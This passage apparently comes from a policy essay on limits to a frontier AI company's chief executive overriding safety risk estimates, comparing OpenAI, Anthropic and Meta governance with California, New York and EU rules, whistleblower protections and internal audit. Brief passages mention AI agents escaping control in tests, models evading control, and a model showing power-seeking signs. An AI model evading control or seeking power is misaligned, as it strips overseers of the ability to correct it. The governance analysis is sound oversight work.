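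Fried thinks OpenAI's directors also harmed their own cause. Altman is still in charge, and several researchers who worried about safety have left. Fried goes too far in saying that every director who cared about safety has gone, since D'Angelo voted for Altman's dismissal and remains on the board. Fried and Reiter compare only three companies, and the third, Anthropic, has not yet faced such a conflict. A board that had collected written evidence, found a successor first and explained its decision might have done better.

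A frontier AI company depends on a few hundred people whom a rival would hire within days, so its board can't safely dismiss a chief executive if those people would leave too. Delaying one model is a much smaller step, and employees are unlikely to resign over it.

### The promises of October 2025

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee six months after Altman's return. OpenAI (2024) named him one of the four directors leading it. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, on which he also sat. He left the committee later that year, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

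In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control, and it appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object in return for 20 commitments, set out in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and a similar Delaware document. The Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can require the company to reduce a risk, if necessary by halting a release. Kolter, who leads the committee, told O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, that the agreements largely confirmed powers it already had.

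When OpenAI's directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. Suppose a model would earn $2 billion before the end of the year, but the safety team puts the risk of severe harm at 5%. The directors may not count the $2 billion as a benefit to stockholders. However, Altman could still argue that the money would pay for safety research, or that a less careful competitor will get ahead if OpenAI waits. The rule allows both arguments because they are about the mission.

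The rule also applies only to safety and security decisions, and OpenAI has not explained publicly what counts as one. Releasing a model clearly counts, but moving two evaluators to a product team might not, although it could change the next risk estimate. The contract that gives the SSC its right of approval is not public either.

The table sets some of the commitments against what outsiders know about them.

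| Commitment | Public record by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| The SSC can require safeguards or halt a release | Kolter testified that it had formally requested two delays |
| The SSC's chair sits only on the Foundation's board but can observe the company's board meetings | Kolter still has this role |
| At least one other director sits only on the Foundation's board within a year | The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined in September 2026 |
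| The company gives the Foundation the staff and resources it needs, free of charge | The agreement is unpublished, and Not For Private Gain found no sign of staff dedicated to overseeing the company |
| The company publishes a yearly report on its progress towards the mission | It had not published the first by September 2026 |

### Two delays and no pushback

In November 2025 Kolter wouldn't say whether the SSC had ever delayed a release. In May 2026 he testified at the Musk trial that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review. He said nobody had pushed back.

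This is good evidence that the SSC does more than approve what it receives, but it is weak evidence about what would happen in a serious conflict. Suppose OpenAI's leaders would resist half of all formal requests for a delay. The chance that they would accept two in a row is still:

0.5 × 0.5 = 25%

The committee may also have asked for delays only when it expected agreement, or when a delay would do the company little harm. Kolter didn't identify the models or say how long the delays lasted.

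In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the group Not For Private Gain called the outcome a substantial improvement on OpenAI's original proposal. By September 2026 the group doubted that the OpenAI Foundation was using its powers. Nine of the Foundation's ten directors also sat on the company's board, and directors who approve a release for the company are unlikely to condemn it for the Foundation. By the group's count, six of the ten had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models, and the two newest directors run companies that are large customers of OpenAI.

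The group also pointed out that the SSC's members are part-time, and it knew of nobody employed to help them. Kolter also runs a university department. At the trial, Taylor described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. If the directors see it that way, the SSC probably gets most of its information from the company it is supposed to check. The Foundation could have helpers unknown to outsiders. A small committee doesn't have to repeat every test, but it does need someone who can read the raw results and notice that a test is missing.

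Christiano's appointment answers some of this criticism. He led OpenAI's alignment research until 2021, was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and has evaluated frontier models for the US government. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would join the SSC and attend the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. He is unlikely to need persuading that the risk is real, since in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) he puts the chance of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at about 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three, though he calls these figures subjective and imprecise. He also writes that joining does not mean he endorses OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge every developer by behaviour and results they can verify.

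Christiano is only one member of the SSC, and he also works for the government. O'Brien reported in 2025 that the SSC's three members other than Kolter all sat on the company's board. If that is still so, they can outvote Kolter and Christiano three to two. On the Foundation's full board, directors who also serve the company now outnumber the others nine to two.

Safety staff can bypass the chief executive by writing to the SSC directly. Korbak, Wang and Balesni did so in 2026, just after OpenAI had fired them. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they told the committee that the way they were fired had made former colleagues afraid to speak. This is only their side of the dispute. Still, the SSC won't hear much from employees who expect to be dismissed, whatever powers it has.

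California Attorney General Rob Bonta, who negotiated the state's commitments from OpenAI, said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions would ensure that OpenAI prioritised safety. On 16 November 2026 he sued the company and the Foundation over the Hugging Face incident. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during tests. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI replies that every major lab has found the same problem and that it has strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations. If the number is right, it would be useful to know how many of these cases reached the SSC, and how soon.

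The arrangement may also change when OpenAI sells shares to the public, which it reportedly plans to do in 2027 or sooner. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the SSC will keep its rights after the sale. Fried wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to alter the agreement because investors disliked it.

### The trust that elects Anthropic's directors

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) influences the company mainly through its board, although it also helps approve some Risk Reports. Anthropic describes it as a body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company. They hold a special class of stock (Class T) that lets them elect and remove some of the directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by lawyers who advised on the design, explains that the number of directors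 the Trust could elect was to grow over time. The Trust can now elect a majority of the board.

The trustees elect their own successors, so neither the chief executive nor the stockholders can directly fill the Trust with allies. Anthropic wants trustees with experience of AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, but recent appointments have tended to go to people from non-technical fields. Anthropic chose Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar for his background in law and international affairs, and welcomed Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, for his knowledge of economic shocks. They may be excellent at judging executives, but they aren't the obvious people to ask whether a test of a model's biological knowledge was hard enough.

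NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the Trust can't directly dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It would have to persuade the directors to do so, or replace the directors it elects until a majority agreed. The chief executive might release the disputed model in the meantime. The Trust also has no known equivalent of the SSC's power to halt a single release.

Anthropic's directors also have a different duty from OpenAI's. As directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation, they must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its public purpose. They could decide to delay a dangerous model even if that cost stockholders a great deal, but they would have to weigh that cost, which OpenAI's directors are supposed to ignore.

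### Who can switch the Trust off?

Critics have long worried that Anthropic's investors could remove the Trust. *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it, and criticized Anthropic for not publishing the details. Before Anthropic's listing documents became public, Gioino reported that a large enough majority of investors could end the Trust and remove the directors it had appointed.

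Fried considers this "kill switch" an advantage. Trustees who know that investors can remove them will avoid extreme decisions, so a crisis like OpenAI's is less likely. But they may also back down when a model is both very dangerous and very profitable, which is when a limit on the chief executive would matter most. OpenAI's directors faced no kill switch in 2023, and staff and investors reversed their decision anyway, so giving investors this power formally may change less than it seems to.

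Anthropic's listing documents from autumn 2026 show that its seven co-founders, including Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, control an entity called Founder LLC. It holds one Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that public investors share the other 49.9%. The founders together also own about 1.7 billion ordinary shares, so their total share of the vote is higher than 50.1%.

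The seven founders decide by majority how to cast the Class F vote, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Amodei and his sister would so need two of the other five to agree with them. This limits him, though perhaps only mildly, because the seven have stayed together since they left OpenAI in 2020.

If the Class F share counts in a vote on ending the Trust, outside investors can no longer end it without the founders. This protects the trustees from those investors but makes them more dependent on people close to the chief executive. If the share doesn't count, the Trust's survival depends on investors, most of whom presumably bought their shares to make money.

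Because the Trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some of the usual rules on independent committees. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the board's nominating and governance committee. The board also has a safety and risk committee. Its two members, according to the filing, were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan works in an industry that must prove its products safe before selling them, but neither man is an AI researcher.

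The Trust has the legal power to change who runs Anthropic, and under the company's rules it receives staff criticism of the Risk Reports. Nobody knows whether the Trust could survive using that power. If it forced Amodei out, some of the other founders might leave too, and hundreds of employees might follow them to a competitor, the same threat that defeated OpenAI's board.

### When the founder has the votes

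At Meta, the board can't win even the formal contest. Mark Zuckerberg, its founder and chief executive, owns roughly 13% of the company, almost entirely in shares that carry ten votes each. Most other shares carry one. His share of the vote is therefore about:

(10 × 0.13) / (10 × 0.13 + 0.87) ≈ 60%

Zuckerberg has 60% of the votes at Meta, so he can elect the whole board and replace any director who opposes him. If an independent director convinced every colleague that Meta's next model was too dangerous to release, the board could order a delay or even dismiss Zuckerberg. He could then use his votes to install directors who would reverse the decision, and directors who know this have little reason to oppose him.

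Other stockholders can't force a change either. For years, activists raised children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, and the company resisted them. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, according to The Straits Times. Zuckerberg could safely ignore the activists' proposals at the time, though the agreement doesn't prove that they would have prevented the harm.

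SpaceX, which bought Musk's AI company xAI in 2026, also concentrated power in Musk as chief executive when it went public. Altman testified at the trial that Musk had once wanted similar control of OpenAI and had wanted it to pass to his children. Musk says instead that he was defending OpenAI's safety mission.

Founder control can help a cautious chief executive. Investors in Meta couldn't dismiss Zuckerberg for holding back a profitable model, and Anthropic's founders similarly say their own votes will help protect the company's mission from the market. But this only works while the founder agrees with the safety team. When they disagree, a director at Meta can ask to see the original risk estimate, have an objection recorded in the minutes, and resign publicly, but none of these would stop the release.

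## What do the law and protected dissent add?

A chief executive who can replace the company's directors, as Mark Zuckerberg can at Meta, still can't override state law. Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and New York will do the same from 1 January 2027. Under both laws, the company rather than the state estimates a model's risk and approves its release, but the state can sue the company for breaking its own rules or misleading people about the danger.

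### What California requires

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of California's law. Most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. Their frameworks must cover ten subjects, including how the company sets its thresholds, how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding on a release, and which internal governance practices ensure these processes are followed.

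The law doesn't specify who should estimate the risk or who may accept it. Apparently, a company could legally let its chief executive write every estimate alone, as long as it described this arrangement and followed it.

When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. For models it uses internally, the developer sends summaries of its assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

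The law also bars developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks either. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

Only the attorney general can sue for these violations. The company, not the chief executive, pays the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. Even the smallest company covered takes in that much revenue in about 17 and a half hours, so the fine alone wouldn't deter a chief executive who expected a release to earn $2 billion. A lawsuit that exposed the company's internal documents might worry that executive more. Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, but they must keep the full version for five years.

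### Would a substituted estimate break the law?

Suppose the severe harm in the earlier example, which had a 1% limit and estimates of 5% and 0.5%, meets California's definition of catastrophic.

In a bad-faith override, the chief executive has no real reason to doubt the team's estimate of a 5% risk but wants to release the model, so the company publishes a summary stating that its assessment found a 0.5% risk. Publishing that summary would almost certainly be illegal. It misstates what the assessment found, and the difference is material because the true figure would have stopped the release. The company has also broken its own framework, and claiming to have followed it would be a second false statement.

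Even if the chief executive sincerely believed that the team had made a mistake, the statement must also have been reasonable. A court would probably ask what evidence the chief executive had for a tenfold reduction, whether the team had seen it, and how the team replied. A well-supported estimate of 0.5% could still mislead readers if the company presented it as the safety team's finding.

The chief executive could avoid that problem by publishing both figures and the reasons for the disagreement. Nothing in that statement would be false, so the only question left would be whether the framework allowed a release based on the chief executive's figure. Such a release would be easier to defend under Anthropic's policy, in which the chief executive helps judge whether a risk assessment is adequate, than under a framework that left the estimate to the experts.

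Both cases become harder to prove if the false figure appears only in a memo to the board. The ban isn't expressly limited to public statements, but a company could argue that a note between its own officers isn't a statement by the company. A prosecutor would also struggle to show that a rating of "low" was false if the framework never defined the term, whereas they can show that 0.5% isn't 5%.

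The law covers the four forms of override unevenly:

| Form of override | When it would probably break SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Replacing the estimate | The company publishes the new figure as the result of its assessment |
| Moving the threshold | The company hides the change or gives a false reason for it |
| Reversing the burden of proof | The framework states what the evidence must show before a release, and the company ignores this |
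| Shaping the inputs | The company skips tests that its framework promised, or implies that it ran them |

A company that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. If it raised its risk limit a week before a release, the public might not find out until 23 days after the release. Publication would still make it harder for the company to pass off the change as ordinary compliance, but it would come too late to affect the decision to release.

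### The four roles in the European code

The European Union's code of practice is voluntary, but signing it is one way for developers of the most capable models to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is much more specific than California's law about who should do what. It divides responsibility for severe risks into four parts:

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who should hold it |
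|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee or another suitable independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and responding to serious incidents | Executives in charge of research or products |
| Support and monitoring | Conducting risk assessments and checking how the owners manage risk | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who isn't in charge of research or products |
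| Assurance | Telling the overseers whether the whole process is adequate | The head of internal audit or someone similar |

This comes close to the division between estimating a risk and accepting it. The executives who want to release the product own its risk, and a colleague with no product to release assesses that risk. A chief executive presumably couldn't be that colleague, because the chief executive is in charge of both research and products.

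Companies that adopt the arrangement count as having allocated responsibility properly, but others can try to show that a different structure suits them. An EU bank can't remove its head of risk without the board's approval, and the code's section on responsibilities has no equivalent rule. A chief executive could appoint an independent risk officer and then replace that officer because of an unwelcome first estimate.

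The code does include measures against quieter forms of pressure. Management must check whether the people in these roles have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Companies must also promote a "healthy risk culture". The code's examples include staff being able to challenge decisions about risk, assessors having enough independence to be unbiased, and anonymous surveys showing that people are comfortable raising concerns. Another example is that the company doesn't retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about a model's risks that they reasonably believe is true. Retaliation here includes bad performance reviews and a hostile workplace as well as dismissal.

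These are only examples, so a company can fail to meet one without breaking the code. The right to challenge a decision is weaker than formal dissent at NASA, because the code doesn't require anyone more senior to answer the challenge.

Signatories must give the EU's AI Office their report on a model by the time they put the model on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The office can allow a delay of up to 15 business days if the company is acting in good faith and sends an interim report. Signatories must also keep track of their key decisions about risk and be able to show them to the office on request. A chief executive who changed an estimate would therefore risk deceiving a regulator as well as the board.

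CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter went far beyond what the industry was doing and could improve safety if enough companies adopted it. The experts who led the drafting wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people so that it would have enough staff to read the reports. They also thought existing protection for whistleblowers was too limited, and recommended a dedicated channel for reports about AI, which the office has since opened.

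### New York and Congress

New York's governor signed the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. Like California's law, it requires developers to follow their published frameworks and bans false statements, with the same exception. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

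New York is also creating an office to carry out the law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the state's financial regulator, which houses the office, has broad power to make rules. The regulator could perhaps require companies' frameworks to state who may change a risk estimate. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that a new centre at Binghamton University will review the frameworks with the office and evaluate advanced AI systems itself. If the centre gets enough access, the state could compare a company's risk estimate with one from people the chief executive doesn't employ.

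Legislators have been less willing to require outside checks. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final act dropped the third-party audits and whistleblower protections that were in earlier drafts. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described a version of SB 53 that would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but the final law doesn't require them. Illinois will require independent audits of compliance from the start of 2027. An auditor could discover that the published 0.5% had replaced a 5% in the files, even if nobody on the safety team had complained.

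Congress has not yet passed a comparable law. The main safety bill, the FRONTIER Act, dates to 23 July 2026 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). It would make developers publish plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent verification. In September it was still waiting for a committee hearing. The bill is part of a package that would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to the office of one of the package's sponsors.

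The bill would also let the US commerce secretary suspend work on a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). To use that power, the secretary would need a reliable risk estimate, and at first would probably have to rely on the company's. Two other bills would go further. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut down their systems and let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophes. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced development until a new agency existed. Democrats will control both houses from January, but it is still unclear what AI legislation they will produce, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026).

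### Why OpenAI has two frameworks

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet these legal duties. The document is the company's official framework under California's law and the public summary of the framework it must have under the European code.

In its section on who is responsible for risk, which is four short paragraphs long, OpenAI makes one subsidiary responsible for complying with California's law and another, OpenAI Ireland, for complying with the European code. OpenAI Ireland's board oversees severe risks for EU purposes. For more detail on release decisions, the section refers readers to Appendix B of the *Preparedness Framework*, under which the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision. The section doesn't identify the executives who hold the European code's other three roles, though the fuller version that goes to the AI Office may.

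Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI's new framework a "watered-down version" of the *Preparedness Framework*. The new framework leaves out the promise to stop developing a model that reaches a Critical threshold. In the older framework, OpenAI promised to work with outsiders on tests, but in the new one it only "may" seek their input. The new framework also doesn't make the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) responsible for judging thresholds and safeguards. Instead, OpenAI uses the group's recommendations "as available and appropriate" in its reasons for accepting a risk. The new framework mostly covers models OpenAI has released, although it applies to some internal uses.

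The last two differences matter most for overrides. If a chief executive released a model without waiting for the SAG's judgement, the company could defend the release more easily under the legal document than under one that required that judgement.

OpenAI (2026) explains that the *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law, while the new framework applies the relevant parts to specific legal duties. The two also define catastrophic risk differently, and only the new one depends on the amount of computing power used in training. The explanation is reasonable, and the new framework isn't weaker in every respect, since it covers harmful manipulation and more ways to lose control of a model.

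The critics are still right about the incentive. If a company can be fined for breaking any promise in one document but not for breaking those in another, its lawyers will want to put the demanding promises in the second. California made this possible by requiring companies to keep their promises but letting them decide how much to promise.

The voluntary document may still have some legal force. California's attorney general could argue that the reference to Appendix B makes the appendix part of the official framework. OpenAI could reply that pointing readers to more detail doesn't turn that detail into a legal commitment. But the ban on misleading statements applies anywhere a developer describes how it manages catastrophic risk. If OpenAI told the public that the SAG reviews every covered release and then secretly skipped that review, it could break the ban without breaking the official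 framework. According to Not For Private Gain, critics have already accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety laws when it released GPT-5.3-Codex.

### Who can report an override?

An attorney general who reads a published risk estimate of 0.5% cannot know that it used to be 5% unless someone inside the company reveals it. That person will want to know whether they can do so without losing their job.

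SB 53 gives special protection to "covered employees", whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate. The company can't punish them for reporting or use a contract to prevent it. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's rules on frontier AI.

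Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, object that California protects safety warnings only if they concern risks on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. This is a fair criticism of the first ground, but the second, which covers false statements, may be more useful against an override. An evaluator whose 5% risk estimate became 0.5% in a published summary can report the false statement without having to show that a catastrophe is likely.

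Employees outside the safety team, such as a product manager who saw the email ordering the change, don't get this protection, but they can still report violations under California's general whistleblower law.

Large developers must also give covered employees a way to report concerns anonymously within the company, and must update the person who made a report every month. The company must share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, but if a report accuses one of them of wrongdoing, it doesn't have to share the report with that person. Directors could therefore learn of an accusation against the chief executive without the chief executive seeing it, though the law doesn't clearly forbid the company from showing it to the chief executive. Anthropic's own policy has no explicit rule for this case. A quarterly update may also arrive long after a release,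 so an employee who wants to stop the release would do better to contact the attorney general or a director at once.

### Retaliation

Employers rarely say they are firing someone for raising a concern. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of misconduct, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and other employees may conclude that objecting is dangerous even if the company is telling the truth.

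SB 53 makes such cases easier to win. An employee has to show that their report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed them anyway. A judge can order temporary relief during the case, and must consider whether the dismissal would deter other employees from speaking up. But these rules help only covered employees who made a protected report, and concerns about children's safety might well fall outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

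The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover more people and more kinds of danger. It would protect employees and contractors who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the danger is legal and well short of a catastrophe. Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal law has used this standard for government employees for decades. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, tried to fast-track it in late September and that it was still pending in early November. Grassley has also proposed almost identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes.

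The New York attorney general's new AI enforcement unit has invited employees to complain, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). The RAISE Act doesn't protect employees who complain. But Sayidali and colleagues note that New York's general whistleblower law is unusual in protecting more than reports of illegal conduct, so the act's lack of protection may do less harm there than it would elsewhere.

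### Confidentiality

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after the press reported this. That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter in which they asked for a right to warn the public and complained that confidentiality agreements prevented them from speaking. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee quotes their view that companies' custom-made governance structures could not overcome the financial incentive to avoid oversight.

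SB 53 only partly grants what they asked for. It stops developers from using contracts to block reports to the authorities, but it doesn't protect covered employees who go to a newspaper. California also exempts their reports from its public records law, with good reason, since a report might explain how to misuse or steal a model. But if the attorney general received a well-founded report and did nothing, the public might never find out.

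Secrecy inside the company can matter just as much. Suppose that ten people know the chief executive replaced an estimate, and that each independently has a 20% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does so depends heavily on how many know and how frightened they are:

| People who know | Each has a 20% chance of reporting | Each has a 5% chance of reporting |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89% | 40% |
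| 2 | 36% | 10% |

These figures are made up, and real colleagues influence one another. Still, a company could greatly reduce the chance of a report without threatening anyone, just by telling fewer people about each estimate. Anonymity also protects people less in a small group. If only two evaluators ran a test, the chief executive can easily guess who complained about its result.

### Do staff use these channels?

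The first official figures are due from 1 January 2027, when California's attorney general must start publishing yearly anonymised totals of the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. The state's Office of Emergency Services must do the same for critical safety incidents. New York's first report on incidents is due in 2028. These totals will not show how many employees used a company's internal channel, or how often a report changed a decision.

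The totals will also be hard to interpret. If California receives no reports, companies may be behaving well, employees may be afraid, or few employees may know they are covered. A company with many reports might have a serious problem or staff who trust the system. The European code treats active use of internal channels as a sign of health, and pairs this measure with anonymous surveys that ask whether people are comfortable raising concerns. The surveys would help distinguish a company with few problems from one whose staff keep quiet about them.

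The few cases outsiders know about are discouraging. Three researchers OpenAI fired have said that former colleagues are afraid to speak, and the federal workplace-safety agency never investigated David Lochridge's complaint about the Titan submersible. A law like SB 53 would have given Lochridge a stronger claim against retaliation, but it couldn't have made the agency investigate.

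## Which further limits have been proposed, and would they hold?

Whistleblower laws help only if an employee notices that a leader has overridden an estimate and dares to report it. Other proposals would assign someone to check for overrides, or would require the chief executive to get someone else's agreement before overriding an estimate. Most of these proposals come from banking and other older industries, and AI companies have so far adopted only parts of them.

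### Three lines

Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), wants AI companies to adopt the three lines model, which most listed companies use to divide up risk management. His *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) describes who would belong to each line. The first line, which takes the risks, consists of research leads and product managers, under the executive in charge of research or products. The second line, which includes the risk management and legal teams, helps the first line and challenges its work. The third line is internal audit, which checks the other two and reports to the board.

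A chief risk officer would be responsible for the risk management process and report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. Schuett (2024), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, explains that the risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, while the head of internal audit tells it how much to trust those reports. In the running example, the risk officer might report a risk of 0.5%, and the head of internal audit might add that the recorded estimate was 5% until Friday.

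A drawback of Schuett's version is that the first line estimates the risk, so the executive who wants to release the model is also responsible for the estimate, and the second line can only challenge it. The European code of practice gives risk assessment to an executive who isn't in charge of research or products, which seems safer. But that executive and the head of products both normally work for the chief executive, and only internal audit reports to the board instead. As with NASA's technical authorities, the separation protects the estimate better from middle managers than from the chief executive.

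### What an auditor could check

Schuett suggests that auditors examine how a company chooses which tests to run, since it may never look for some dangers. They could also sit in on discussions of test results and challenge interpretations that seem too optimistic. Auditors could attend meetings, interview people and read documents to find out whether staff follow the safety framework.

Internal auditors could also take reports from whistleblowers. In Schuett's example, an engineer sees early signs that a model seeks power, and a research lead threatens to fire the engineer for saying so. An auditor could take the warning to the board without going through the research lead, and the sensitive details would stay inside the company. Schuett acknowledges that this isn't a typical job for internal audit.

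*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes audits of the model, of the systems around it, and of the company's governance. Governance audits cover "override controls", release decisions and the work of safety committees. They are the cheapest and least disruptive kind, because auditors mostly interview people and read documents. Their findings also stay valid longest, because companies rarely change who decides what.

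A company can pass such an audit and still be unsafe. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that attackers broke into in 2017. It had risk registers and written procedures for handling incidents, but had not fixed known flaws in its software. Similarly, an auditor who confirms that the team's 5% estimate reached the board won't discover that the true risk is 20%.

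Auditors also work slowly compared with AI companies. They usually review high-risk areas once a year, while Gomez and colleagues cite a figure of about 110 days between major model releases, or roughly three releases per audit. Gomez and colleagues recommend that ambitious companies also be able to run rapid reviews, which take six to eight weeks and give more limited assurance. A release without the required safety approvals could trigger such a review. The auditors would report weeks after the release, so they would be much better at discovering an override than at preventing one, though a chief executive who expects a review may be more careful.

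### Friction and capture

Schuett acknowledges that auditors could delay releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4 in 2023, and he thinks auditors would probably still have found flaws in some of its methods. Repeating the assessment could have delayed the release by further weeks or months. He considers such a delay good for society and perhaps for the company, but its researchers may just find the auditors annoying.

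His second worry is that senior managers can capture the auditors, who may face informal pressure even if they are independent on paper. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* cites research from other industries in which people complained that internal auditors intervened too late or sided with management. Schuett thinks whether this happens depends on how a company sets up the audit unit and whom it hires. That is probably true, but a chief executive who wants weak auditors has a lot of influence over both. He also warns that few people know much about both auditing and AI.

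Outside specialists could add independence and expertise. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent head of audit inside the company who brings in outside specialists for particular reviews. Employees know the company and have access to its confidential information, but people outside the company may not trust its reviews of itself. An outside firm is more credible, but the company has to share sensitive information with it, and the firm may want to sell the company other services.

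When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it relied mainly on the company's answers about a detailed list of assumptions and did little direct inspection of the sensitive evidence behind them. This compromise protects secrets well, but it would be a poor way to catch a chief executive who had influenced the answers.

There is little evidence on whether these limits would work at an AI company. Schuett cites studies that associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention elsewhere, but he describes his argument for the three lines model as theoretical. Fraud is also easier to find than a risk estimate that is too low because of whom the company hired, since fraud often leaves false invoices or missing money.

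When Schuett wrote, no frontier AI developer appeared to have an internal audit unit. Most of the twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* still gave internal audit no role in December 2025. OpenAI has since promised regular legal and compliance reviews of its risk management. These reviews are useful, but Schuett's scheme assigns them to the second line of defense rather than to internal audit.

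### A risk officer who is hard to dismiss

OpenAI's closest equivalent to a chief risk officer has been its head of Preparedness. When Dylan Scandinaro took the job, Sam Altman planned to work with him on changes across the company, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. Working closely with the chief executive helps a risk officer get things done, but it helps much less when the two disagree, which is when a separate line to the board is meant to be used.

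A critic of Anthropic's policy has suggested protecting its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) more strongly, with a three-year contract that the company can neither renew nor end early. The officer would not have to please the chief executive to keep the job or win a second term. Three years would also be a long time for this industry, since Scandinaro and a predecessor each led the Preparedness team for less than a year.

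But a fixed term also protects a bad appointment. If the chief executive chooses a risk officer who always agrees with them, the board has to keep that person for three years. An officer whose term can't be renewed may also hope for another job at the company. It would be better if the board chose the officer and only the board could dismiss them, as with heads of risk at EU banks. The board would also explain any dismissal to an outside reviewer. The officer would still need staff and standing, since the American banks that appointed risk officers because the law required it don't seem to have become safer.

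### Board approval and outside review

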